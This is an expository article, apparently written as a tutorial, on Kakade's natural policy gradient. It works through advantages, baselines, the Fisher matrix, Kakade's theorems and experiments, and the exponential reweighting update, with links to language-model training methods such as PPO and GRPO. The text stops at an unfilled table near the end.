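# The natural policy gradient and its use in training language models

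## Policies, advantages and the ordinary policy gradient

A policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation, and the natural policy gradient is a rule for improving a policy by trial and error. Sham Kakade set out the rule in *A Natural Policy Gradient* in 2001. An ordinary gradient step raises expected reward fastest for a given change in the policy's parameters, while Kakade's step raises it fastest for a given change in the policy's behaviour, as measured by the Fisher matrix. In its simplest exact form, the rule multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor, which is larger for actions that do better than the policy's average, and then rescales the probabilities to add to one.

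A language model is also a policy, since it assigns a probability to every continuation of a text, and developers train it after pretraining by rewarding good responses. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, which Kakade co-authored, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trace two influential training methods, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and its successor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), back to Kakade's early theory. Researchers also use the natural policy gradient as a stand-in for methods that are hard to analyse. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO, changes the spread of a model's probabilities. They found the real update hard to model directly, so they analysed the ordinary and natural policy gradients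 instead. *Taming Extreme Tokens* (2026) modifies GRPO based on a formula by Cui and colleagues that predicts this spread under the natural policy gradient. How well such results apply to real training depends on how closely it matches the rule's assumptions. The simple exponential form, for example, assumes that the trainer knows how good every action is.

### States, actions and advantages

Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, describes a task in terms of states and actions. For a program that plays chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and the policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the program plays move $a$ in position $s$. The reward is a number that scores the outcome, such as 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, so every move before the last has a reward of 0.

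The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the total reward that the policy collects from that state onwards, on average. If the program wins 40% of its games from some position, the value of the position is 0.4. The action-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same average when the first action is $a$ and the policy chooses all the later ones. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

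Suppose the program has two possible moves in this position. It plays the first a quarter of the time and wins 70% of those games, and it plays the second the rest of the time and wins 30%. The value of the position is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4, so the moves have advantages of +0.3 and −0.1. Weighted by how often the program plays each move, the advantages average to zero. This holds in every state and for every policy, because the value is the average of the action-values under the same weights. Advantages depend on the policy as well as the task, so they would change if the program learned to play endgames better, even though the rules of chess stayed the same.

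*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) defines these quantities with a discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) omits this factor for language models because their responses always end, so the total reward is finite without it.

### A policy with three actions

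A single state with three actions is enough to show most of what the natural policy gradient does.

| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Probability × advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.05 | +0.775 | +0.03875 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.35 | +0.275 | +0.09625 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | −0.225 | −0.13500 |

The average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.225. Nothing happens after the action, so each action-value equals the reward, and subtracting 0.225 gives the advantage. The last column sums to zero. The best action is rare and the worst is the most common. Similarly, a language model may be able to write a correct solution to a hard problem but rarely do so.

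Most policies of this kind store unnormalised scores, called logits, and compute the probabilities from them with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{\theta_a}}{\sum_b e^{\theta_b}}.$$

Logits of 0, 1.95 and 2.48 for A, B and C have exponentials of about 1, 7 and 12. Dividing these by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. Adding the same number to all three logits does not change the probabilities. A policy is tabular if it has a separate logit for each state-action pair, so that a trainer can change one logit without changing the others.

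Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

The entropy here is 0.82, using natural logarithms. It would be 1.10, the maximum for three actions, if all three were equally likely, and 0 if the policy always took the same action.

The KL divergence measures how far a new policy $\pi'$ is from an old one:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \pi'(a)\log\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi(a)}.$$

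The divergence is zero only when the two policies agree. Moving five percentage points of probability from C to A gives a divergence of 0.021. Moving them from C to B gives 0.0056, about a quarter as much, because the divergence depends on ratios, and the first change doubles the probability of A while the second raises that of B by only a seventh. The divergence also depends on the order of the policies, and exchanging old and new changes the first figure to 0.018.

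### Deriving the ordinary policy gradient

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters, which are three logits in the example and may be billions of weights in a language model. With one state, the expected reward is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a).$$

Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so the gradient is $\sum_a r(a)\nabla\pi_\theta(a)$. In this form it is of little use to a trainer who can try only some of the actions. But the derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a) = \nabla\pi_\theta(a)/\pi_\theta(a)$, which rearranges to $\nabla\pi_\theta(a) = \pi_\theta(a)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)$. Putting this into the sum gives

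$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big].$$

The log-derivative step turns a sum over all actions into an average over the actions that the policy takes, which a trainer can estimate by sampling. The trainer draws an action, observes its reward, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the action's log-probability, and moves the parameters slightly in the resulting direction. This method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 and Huang and colleagues describe as the basis for PPO and GRPO.

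The same step works for tasks with many states. The probability of a whole sequence of states and actions is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on $\theta$. What remains for each action is the gradient of its log-probability times the reward that follows it, which on average is the action-value:

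$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$. Kakade started from an equivalent expression in which the objective is the long-run average reward and $d(s)$ is the share of time the policy spends in $s$.

### Subtracting a baseline

A baseline is a number $b$ that the trainer subtracts from the reward before the update. It adds nothing to the expected gradient, because probabilities always sum to one and the gradient of a constant is zero:

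$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)\big] = b\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

In a task with many states, the baseline can depend on the state. Choosing $b = V^\pi(s)$ replaces the action-value in the gradient with the advantage.

The proof requires a baseline that does not depend on the sampled action. Language-model training often uses the average reward of a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt as the baseline, which violates this condition because the average includes the reward of the response being evaluated. Han and Hu show that the resulting estimate is exactly $(G-1)/G$ times the unbiased estimate that leaves each response's own reward out of its baseline. The step is therefore slightly shorter but has the same direction.

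Baselines reduce noise in the gradient estimate. The baseline that minimises variance is a weighted average of the rewards, in which an action counts for more if its log-probability has a larger gradient. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, say that this baseline is the value, which is a good rule of thumb but not exact. In the three-action example, the variance of a one-sample gradient, summed over the three logits, is 0.109 without a baseline, 0.042 with the average reward of 0.225 as the baseline, and 0.026 with a baseline of 0.40.

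### How the update changes each logit

For a softmax policy with one state, the derivative of the sampled action's log-probability, $\log\pi(a')$, with respect to the logit $\theta_a$ is $1-\pi(a)$ if $a = a'$ and $-\pi(a)$ otherwise. The table gives the resulting changes in the logits of A, B and C, in that order, for a step size of 1.

| Sampled action | Probability | Changes without a baseline | Changes with a baseline of 0.225 |
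|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | +0.950, −0.350, −0.600 | +0.736, −0.271, −0.465 |
| B | 0.35 | −0.025, +0.325, −0.300 | −0.014, +0.179, −0.165 |
| C | 0.60 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.011, +0.079, −0.090 |
| Weighted average | | +0.039, +0.096, −0.135 | +0.039, +0.096, −0.135 |

Single updates differ a good deal between the two columns, and their averages agree. The averages are also the products of probability and advantage from the earlier table. The algebra is short. Writing $V$ for the average reward, the expected change in the logit of $a$ is

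$$\pi(a)\,r(a) - \pi(a)\,V = \pi(a)\,A(a),$$

times the step size. For a tabular policy with many states, Agarwal and colleagues derive the same product with one more factor, the frequency of visits to the state.

The factor of $\pi(a)$ makes the logit of B rise 2.5 times as fast as that of A, even though the advantage of A is 2.8 times as large, because the policy takes B seven times as often. One step of size 1 along the expected gradient changes the probabilities of the three actions to about 0.054, 0.401 and 0.545 and raises the average reward from 0.225 to 0.254. About 86% of that gain comes from B. The natural policy gradient removes the factor of $\pi(a)$ when every advantage is known.

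The gain of 0.029 also equals the sum of the new probabilities times the old advantages. This is the one-state case of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and John Langford proved in 2002. Under this lemma, a new policy's improvement over an old one equals the total of the old policy's advantages over the states and actions that the new policy visits. In a one-state task, a trainer who knows the current advantages can therefore calculate the gain or loss from any change of policy.

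Language models are not tabular, because their logits share weights. An update that raises one token's logit after one prompt also changes other logits, both after that prompt and after others. The general gradient formula still holds, but the product of probability and advantage describes the gradient with respect to each logit rather than how much the update changes that logit.

### Reading a language model as a policy

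A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers treat either each token or the whole response as the action. In the token reading, which Han and Hu set out, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action adds the next token, and the reward is zero until the response ends and receives its score. If a model would solve a problem 30% of the time from a half-written solution, and 45% of the time after writing a particular next token, that token has an advantage of +0.15. In the response reading, the prompt is the only state and the complete response is a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. The value is then the expected reward for the prompt, and a response's advantage is its reward minus that value. The two readings have the same expected reward and the same ordinary policy gradient, because the probability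 of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They differ in what a trainer must estimate, and *SPPO* (2026) adopts the response reading to avoid dividing one final score among many tokens. However, the response reading has far more possible actions. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ responses of 1,000 tokens, and training samples only a few per prompt. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026) therefore treats exact exponential reweighting of responses as computationally infeasible. The three-action example fits both readings, since A, B and C can be three possible next tokens or three complete responses.

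## Kakade's definition of the natural policy gradient

Kakade's 2001 paper starts from the objection that the ordinary policy gradient depends on the units of the policy's parameters. The ordinary rule changes each parameter $\theta_i$ by a multiple of $\partial J/\partial\theta_i$. If $\theta_i$ were a length in metres, its change would also be in metres, but the derivative would be in reward per metre. A single step size with suitable units could fix this mismatch for one parameter, but not for several parameters with different units.

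Changing a parameter's units can greatly change the result of a gradient step. In the three-action example, suppose the program stores the logit of A as $\theta_A = 10\varphi$ and the trainer adjusts $\varphi$. The set of possible policies stays the same. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to $\varphi$ is ten times the derivative with respect to $\theta_A$, so $\varphi$ moves ten times as far, and converting back to the logit multiplies the movement by ten again. One step of size 1 along the expected gradient now raises the logit of A by 3.875 instead of 0.039. The probabilities of A, B and C become 0.726, 0.116 and 0.158 instead of 0.054, 0.401 and 0.545. Rescaling the logit of B instead of A produces a policy that takes B more than 99.9% of the time.

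Kakade and Brantley work out the general case in their course slides, *Natural Policy Gradient*. If $\theta = M\varphi + b$ for some matrix $M$, a gradient step in $\varphi$ moves $\theta$ along $MM^\top\nabla J$ instead of $\nabla J$.

### Steepest ascent under a general metric

The direction of steepest ascent is the one in which a small step of a given length raises the objective most, so it depends on how length is defined. The ordinary gradient is that direction when the squared length of a step $\Delta$ is the sum of the squared parameter changes. A metric replaces that sum with $\Delta^\top G\,\Delta$, where $G$ is a matrix that may vary with the parameters $\theta$ and gives every nonzero step a positive length.

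For a small step, the gain in expected reward is about $\nabla J^\top\Delta$. The steepest step maximises this gain subject to $\Delta^\top G\,\Delta = \varepsilon^2$. With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, the condition for a maximum is $\nabla J = 2\lambda G\Delta$, so $\Delta$ is a multiple of $G^{-1}\nabla J$. The constraint determines the multiple:

$$\Delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\nabla J^\top G^{-1}\nabla J}}\;G^{-1}\nabla J.$$

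If $G$ is the identity matrix, the natural gradient $G^{-1}\nabla J$ is the ordinary gradient. Otherwise, $G^{-1}$ shortens the step in directions that are long under the metric. Many algorithms drop the square root and multiply $G^{-1}\nabla J$ by a fixed step size, which keeps the step's direction but lets its length vary.

Amari derived this direction in *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* and named it the natural gradient. For parameters that determine a probability distribution, Amari used the Fisher matrix as $G$ because, up to a constant factor, it is the only metric that gives the same distance between two distributions whatever parameters describe them.

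This property removes the problem with units. Let $\theta = M\varphi$ with an invertible $M$. The gradient in the new parameters is $M^\top\nabla J$, and a metric that assigns the same length to the same change of policy becomes $M^\top G M$. The natural gradient in the new parameters is then

$$(M^\top G M)^{-1}M^\top\nabla J = M^{-1}G^{-1}\nabla J,$$

and multiplying by $M$ to return to $\theta$ gives $G^{-1}\nabla J$ again. Researchers call such a rule covariant. For a nonlinear change of parameters, the two versions agree only in the limit of small steps.

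Amari mainly applied the natural gradient to learning from examples rather than from reward. Amari (1998) proved in *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* that a learner that follows the natural gradient and uses each example once is, in the long run, as accurate as the best learner that keeps all the examples. Amari also suggested that the natural gradient might avoid or shorten plateaus, the long periods in which a neural network barely improves. The proof is about statistical estimation and does not carry over to reward maximisation, but Kakade tested the suggestion about plateaus on policies.

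### The Fisher matrix of a policy

A policy contains a separate probability distribution for each state, so Kakade defines a Fisher matrix for each state and averages them. With $\psi(s,a) = \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, the definitions are

$$F_s = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\psi(s,a)\,\psi(s,a)^\top,\qquad F = \sum_s d(s)\,F_s,\qquad \widetilde\nabla J = F^{-1}\nabla J.$$

Here $d(s)$ is the share of time that the policy spends in state $s$, and $\widetilde\nabla J$ is the natural policy gradient. A diagonal entry of $F$ is the average squared effect of one parameter on the log-probabilities of the actions taken. An off-diagonal entry measures how much the effects of two parameters overlap.

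The Fisher matrix also gives the KL divergence for small steps. In one state, the divergence between the current policy and the policy after a step $\Delta$ is

$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\theta+\Delta}(a\mid s)}.$$

It is zero at $\Delta = 0$. Its gradient there is $-\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which is also zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The leading term is therefore the second-order one, and its matrix is the average of $-\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta$. Differentiating the logarithm twice gives

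$$-\nabla^2\log\pi_\theta = \psi\psi^\top - \frac{\nabla^2\pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta}.$$

The last term averages to zero, again because the probabilities sum to one. This leaves $F_s$, so $\ell(\Delta)\approx\tfrac12\Delta^\top F_s\Delta$. Kakade and Brantley expand the divergence in the same way for whole sequences of states and actions. The environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, and the divergence per time step is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. The natural policy gradient is therefore the direction that raises expected reward most for a given small KL divergence.

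Swapping the two policies changes the divergence only in terms beyond second order. In the three-action example, moving half a percentage point of probability from C to A gives a divergence of 0.000263 in one direction and 0.000255 in the other, and the Fisher approximation gives 0.000271. The approximation is worse for large changes. Moving five percentage points gives a divergence of 0.021 or 0.018, while the approximation gives 0.027.

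For a tabular policy with one state, the Fisher matrix has $\pi(a)(1-\pi(a))$ on the diagonal and $-\pi(a)\pi(b)$ elsewhere. With probabilities of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, it is

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}0.0475 & -0.0175 & -0.0300\\ -0.0175 & 0.2275 & -0.2100\\ -0.0300 & -0.2100 & 0.2400\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row of the matrix sums to zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the policy unchanged and so has zero length. The matrix therefore has no inverse, although Kakade describes $F_s$ as positive definite, which would guarantee one. A common remedy is to use the pseudoinverse, which inverts the matrix only in directions that change the policy. Another is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, as Kakade did in the experiments.

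Even when the Fisher matrix is invertible, the natural gradient can be very large. Kakade and Brantley consider two actions and a single parameter $\theta$, with probabilities $p = e^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$ and $1-p$. The Fisher matrix is the single number $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. For a fixed KL divergence, the parameter step can therefore be about five times as long at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0 or 1.

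### The natural gradient as a linear fit

Kakade's first theorem gives a way to find the natural gradient without inverting a matrix explicitly. Suppose a trainer approximates the action-values by a linear function $f(s,a) = w^\top\psi(s,a)$, whose features are the derivatives of the log-probability. The best weights minimise the squared error

$$\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(w^\top\psi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big)^2.$$

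Under the theorem, these weights are the natural policy gradient. The proof sets the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero:

$$\sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\psi\psi^\top w = \sum_{s,a} d(s)\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\psi\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

The matrix on the left is $F$ and the sum on the right is $\nabla J$, so $w = F^{-1}\nabla J$.

Sutton and colleagues and, separately, Konda and Tsitsiklis had already studied this kind of fit, called compatible function approximation. They showed that replacing the true action-values in the policy gradient with the fitted values still gives the exact gradient, even if the fit is poor. Kakade showed that the weights of the fit are the natural gradient, so an algorithm that already computes the fit can use the weights directly as its update.

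The features average to zero under the policy in every state, so a linear function of them can represent differences between actions but not the value of the state. $f$ is therefore a fit to both the action-values and the advantages.

The quality of the fit depends on the policy. Suppose each of the three actions has a score that is a fixed number plus $\theta x$, where $x$ is 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The fixed numbers give the usual starting probabilities, but the trainer can change only the shared parameter $\theta$. The features are the values of $x$ minus their average, 0.75. The ordinary gradient is 0.231 and the Fisher matrix is the single number 0.8875, so the natural gradient is 0.261.

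| Action | Probability | Advantage | Feature | Fitted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | +0.775 | +0.25 | +0.065 |
| B | 0.35 | +0.275 | +1.25 | +0.326 |
| C | 0.60 | −0.225 | −0.75 | −0.195 |

The fitted advantages are close to the true ones for B and C but far too low for A. The fit uses one weight for all three actions, and errors on A have little effect on the fit because the policy rarely takes that action. The fitted advantage is even higher for B than for A. A tabular policy has enough parameters to match all three advantages exactly.

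The linear fit also led to practical algorithms. In *Reinforcement learning of motor skills with policy gradients*, Peters and Schaal (2008) trained robot movements by adding up the fitted advantages along each attempt. This sum plus the value of the starting state should equal the attempt's total reward, so each attempt gives one linear equation in the weights and the starting value. With ten policy parameters there are eleven unknowns, so eleven attempts are enough if the task has no randomness. In their tests, this method learned at least ten times faster than earlier policy-gradient methods, and they used it to teach a robot arm to hit a baseball. They also warn that fitting action-values directly can be unreliable, because the fit of a simple function to a complicated one depends heavily on where the samples lie. For example, a line fitted to the left half of a parabola differs greatly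 from one fitted to the right half.

### Long steps and short steps

Kakade's other two theorems compare the natural gradient with policy iteration. Policy iteration estimates the action-values of the current policy, then switches in every state to the action with the highest estimate, a step called greedy improvement.

The second theorem concerns policies of the form $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\propto\exp(\theta^\top\phi_{sa})$, where $\phi_{sa}$ is a list of features of the state and action. For these policies, an infinitely long step along the natural gradient is the same as greedy improvement with the fitted values. A step of size $\alpha$ changes the score of an action from $\theta^\top\phi_{sa}$ to $\theta^\top\phi_{sa}+\alpha w^\top\phi_{sa}$. As $\alpha$ grows, the second term dominates, and all the probability goes to the action with the largest $w^\top\phi_{sa}$. The derivative of the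 log-probability is $\phi_{sa}$ minus its average over actions, and this average is the same for every action in the state, so the action with the largest $w^\top\phi_{sa}$ also has the highest fitted value.

Kakade notes that an infinitely long ordinary step selects an action that is better than average but perhaps not the best. In the tabular three-action example, the expected gradient raises the logit of B fastest, so the probability of B approaches 1 as the step grows. A long natural step selects A, because the fit is exact and A has the largest advantage. With the shared parameter $\theta$, however, B has the largest fitted advantage, so even the natural step selects B.

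The third theorem covers short steps and any smooth policy. After a step of size $\alpha$ along the natural gradient, the new probabilities are

$$\pi_{\theta'}(a\mid s) = \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big(1+\alpha f(s,a)\big) + O(\alpha^2),$$

where $O(\alpha^2)$ stands for an error that shrinks at least as fast as $\alpha^2$. The printed statement of the theorem omits the $\alpha$ in front of $f$, but the last line of its proof includes it. The proof is a first-order expansion. The derivative of $\pi_\theta$ is $\pi_\theta\psi$, the parameters change by $\alpha w$, and the product is $\alpha\pi_\theta\,w^\top\psi = \alpha\pi_\theta f$.

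With the shared parameter and a step size of 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of B by 1.033 and the probability of C by 0.980. The resulting probabilities, 0.050, 0.361 and 0.588, match the exact ones to three decimal places. For tabular policies, the factor $1+\alpha f$ is the first-order approximation of an exponential.

Greedy improvement with fitted values can make a policy worse, and Kakade presents shorter steps as the remedy. Suppose that A earns 0 instead of 1 and has $x = 3$. The average reward is then 0.175, all of it from B. B has a higher $x$ than the common action C, so the fitted values rise with $x$ and rank A first. A full greedy switch to A would reduce the average reward to zero. A natural step of size 1 raises it to 0.211. A step of about 6 raises it to 0.309, the highest value along this line, and longer steps lose the gain.

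Kakade therefore recommends a line search, which tries several step sizes and keeps one that improves the policy. A small enough step always improves the policy if the gradient is nonzero and $F$ is positive definite, because the initial rate of improvement, $\nabla J^\top F^{-1}\nabla J$, is then positive.

### Kakade's experiments

Kakade tested the rule on two small problems and on Tetris. For the small problems, he calculated the exact gradient and followed it continuously, so there was no sampling noise. "Time" in these results is a variable in that calculation, not the number of attempts. Differences in time between the ordinary and natural gradients depend on the lengths of the two vectors as well as their directions.

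The first problem was to keep a number $x$ near zero. At each step the number became $0.7x + u$ plus random noise with variance 1, where $u$ was the policy's action. The penalty at each step was $x^2$. The policy had two parameters, and Kakade multiplied one or the other by 10 to imitate a change of units, adjusting the starting values so that each run began with the same policy. The natural gradient reached a penalty of about 22 roughly a thousand times faster than the ordinary gradient.

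Peters and Schaal explain why the ordinary gradient is slow in a similar control problem, where one parameter sets the response to $x$ and the other sets how much the policy varies its actions at random. Reducing this randomness improves performance immediately, so the ordinary gradient reduces it quickly. The policy then explores very little and learns the best response slowly. The natural gradient reduces the randomness more gradually and takes a more direct route to the best policy.

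Kakade's second problem had two states, $i$ and $j$. In each, the agent could either stay or cross to the other state. Staying in $i$ earned 1, staying in $j$ earned 2 and crossing earned nothing, so the best policy was to move to $j$ and stay there. Under the initial policy, the agent spent 80% of its time in $i$ and 20% in $j$.

The ordinary gradient weights learning in each state by the time that the policy spends there. The starting shares arise, for example, if the policy stays with probability 0.8 in $i$ and 0.2 in $j$. The average reward is then 0.72, and staying is better than crossing by 1.4 in $i$ and by 1.6 in $j$. If each state has one parameter that sets the log-odds of staying, the ordinary gradient is

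$$0.8\times0.8\times0.2\times1.4 = 0.179 \quad\text{for } i,\qquad 0.2\times0.2\times0.8\times1.6 = 0.051\quad\text{for } j.$$

The parameter for $i$ rises 3.5 times as fast as the one for $j$, although staying matters more in $j$. The policy then spends even less time in $j$, which slows learning there further. For each state, the Fisher matrix contains the same share of time and product of probabilities as the gradient. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix cancels these factors, so the natural gradient is 1.4 for $i$ and 1.6 for $j$.

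In Kakade's run, the ordinary gradient raised the average reward faster at first, then stayed on a long plateau near 1. The share of time spent in state $j$ fell from 0.2 to as low as $10^{-7}$ before the policy found the optimum. The natural gradient reached the optimum in about one ten-millionth of the time, and the share of time in $j$ never fell below 0.05. (Kakade's text names state $i$ here, but the best policy leaves $i$ entirely, so the figure must refer to $j$.) The drop to $10^{-7}$ is stronger evidence than the ratio of times because it does not depend on the length of the gradient vectors. At that lowest share, a trainer who learned from samples would see state $j$ about once in ten million steps.

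The Tetris experiments used sampled games, and the policy scored each possible placement of a piece by the heights of the columns, the differences between neighbouring columns, the maximum height and the number of holes. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had used the same features with greedy policy iteration, which improved quickly and then became much worse. Kakade reproduced this but found no explanation. The ordinary gradient performed very poorly, and several additions, including conjugate-gradient methods, a technique for reducing variance and the matrix of second derivatives, did not help. The natural gradient improved the policy greatly within about 100 iterations. It was somewhat slower than greedy policy iteration but did not deteriorate afterwards.

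On a smaller board, with a height of 10 instead of 20, the natural gradient learned faster, but the ordinary gradient eventually reached the same score. Kakade used the smaller board because of the amount of computation required, so the experiment does not show whether the ordinary gradient would have caught up on the full board.

Estimating the Fisher matrix required little extra data, because the trainer already calculates $\psi$ for each action to estimate the ordinary gradient, and the average of $\psi\psi^\top$ over the actions taken estimates $F$. Kakade added about 0.001 times the identity matrix to $F$ in every experiment, because the policies became nearly deterministic and $F$ approached zero. Choosing this amount more carefully could give faster learning and higher Tetris scores, but Kakade did not tune it in the published runs. Storage is a larger obstacle for modern networks,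 since a model with a billion parameters has a Fisher matrix with $10^{18}$ entries. TRPO and related methods therefore avoid forming the full matrix.

### Curvature of the expected reward

The Fisher matrix measures the curvature of the KL divergence, and Kakade stresses that it is not the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the expected reward. The Hessian is

$$\nabla^2 J = \sum_{s,a} d(s)\Big(Q^\pi\,\nabla^2\pi_\theta + \nabla\pi_\theta\,(\nabla Q^\pi)^\top + \nabla Q^\pi\,(\nabla\pi_\theta)^\top\Big).$$

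The last two terms of the Hessian describe how the action-values change with the policy, which the Fisher matrix does not capture. Unlike the first term, the Fisher matrix also does not weight the policy's curvature by the action-values. The natural gradient therefore does not converge as rapidly as Newton's method, which uses the Hessian, and Kakade expects conjugate-gradient methods to be faster close to a maximum.

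Far from a maximum, Newton's method can reduce the reward. In the original shared-parameter example, where A earns 1 and $x = 1$, the expected reward has a slope of 0.231 and a second derivative of +0.077. Newton's method moves to the point where a quadratic approximation of the reward is flat. Because the second derivative is positive, that point is a minimum of the approximation, and the method would change $\theta$ by −3.0, which reduces the reward. The Fisher matrix is 0.8875, which is also positive, but the natural step follows the slope and so changes $\theta$ in the direction that increases the reward. Kakade also argues that slower convergence near a maximum matters little, since most of the improvement happens earlier.

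### Invariance and later work

In the first control problem, the natural gradient's learning curves changed slightly when Kakade rescaled the parameters, although the rule was supposed to be independent of units. Kakade attributed this to averaging over states. Each $F_s$ is an invariant metric for the policy in one state, but the weights $d(s)$ in the average depend on the whole policy and the environment, so Kakade concluded that the average was not invariant.

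Two groups took up the problem. In *Covariant Policy Search*, Bagnell and Schneider (2003) started from the probability distribution over paths, which are whole sequences of states and actions. Each policy determines one such distribution, and the distribution's Fisher matrix leads to a covariant update rule. In *Scaling reinforcement learning paradigms for motor learning*, Peters, Vijayakumar and Schaal (2003) proved that Kakade's averaged version is the true natural gradient.

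The two constructions agree for long paths. The environment's terms drop out of the gradient of a path's log-probability, leaving $\psi_1+\dots+\psi_T$ for a path of $T$ steps. The Fisher matrix is the average of the product of this sum with its transpose. Products from two different time steps average to zero, because the later $\psi$ averages to zero whatever happened before it. Only the averages of the $T$ products $\psi_t\psi_t^\top$ remain, and their sum divided by $T$ approaches Kakade's matrix as the path gets longer.

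The weights $d(s)$ therefore do not break covariance under a change of units. They depend only on what the policy does, so a linear change of parameters turns $F$ into $M^\top FM$, as covariance requires. A more likely cause of the differing curves is the small multiple of the identity matrix that Kakade added to $F$. Multiplying a parameter's effect by 10 multiplies its diagonal entry in $F$ by 100 but leaves the added 0.001 unchanged, so the addition's effect on the step depends on the units.

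Covariance does not settle which metric is best, a question that Kakade left open. Morimura, Uchibe and colleagues (2008), in *A New Natural Policy Gradient by Stationary Distribution Metric*, point out that Kakade's matrix measures changes in the choice of actions but not changes in how often the policy visits each state. Average reward depends on both. For paths that start from the policy's long-run distribution of states, they show that the Fisher matrix is

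$$F_{\text{path}} = F_{\text{state}} + T F,$$

where $F_{\text{state}}$ measures the change in that distribution. Dividing by $T$ makes the first term vanish as $T$ grows. Their alternative uses $T = 1$, which keeps $F_{\text{state}}$ at full weight and discourages sudden changes in the states that the policy visits.

In simulations, Morimura and colleagues found that their method performed better than the ordinary gradient and Kakade's natural gradient when there were many states. However, it requires the derivatives of the state distribution as well as those of the policy. A trainer can calculate the policy's derivatives directly, but must estimate those of the state distribution because the environment's transition probabilities are usually unknown. In a task with only one state, the state distribution cannot change, so $F_{\text{state}}$ is zero and the two metrics are identical.

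## Why each probability is multiplied by the exponential of its advantage

For a tabular policy, the natural policy gradient reduces to a rule that needs no matrix:

$$\pi'(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\eta A(s,a)}}{Z(s)},\qquad Z(s) = \sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,e^{\eta A(s,b)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the old policy, $\pi'$ is the new one, $\eta$ is the step size, and the normaliser $Z(s)$ makes the new probabilities in each state add to one. This exponentiated update follows from the definition of the natural gradient in a few lines of algebra. It also gives the best trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence from the old policy.

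### How the Fisher matrix cancels two factors

The logits of one state have no effect on the probabilities in another, so the Fisher matrix of a tabular policy splits into one block per state. The block for state $s$ is $d(s)$ times the one-state Fisher matrix from the previous section. Multiplying $F$ by a list of logit changes $w(s,a)$ gives

$$(Fw)(s,a) = d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(w(s,a)-\bar w(s)\big),\qquad \bar w(s) = \sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,w(s,b).$$

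The ordinary gradient for the same logit is $d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)$. The natural gradient is a $w$ for which $Fw$ equals the ordinary gradient:

$$d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,\big(w(s,a)-\bar w(s)\big) = d(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a).$$

Dividing both sides by their common factors, the frequency of the state and the probability of the action, leaves $w(s,a)-\bar w(s) = A(s,a)$. Setting $w = A$ satisfies this equation because advantages average to zero under the policy.

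A step of size $\eta$ therefore raises each logit by $\eta A(s,a)$. The softmax function takes the exponential of each new logit, and $e^{\theta+\eta A} = e^{\theta}e^{\eta A}$, so adding $\eta A$ to a logit multiplies the action's probability by $e^{\eta A}$ before rescaling. Rescaling the results so that they add to one gives the formula above. The calculation for the three-action example with a step size of 1 is as follows.

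| Action | Old probability | Advantage | Exponential of advantage | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
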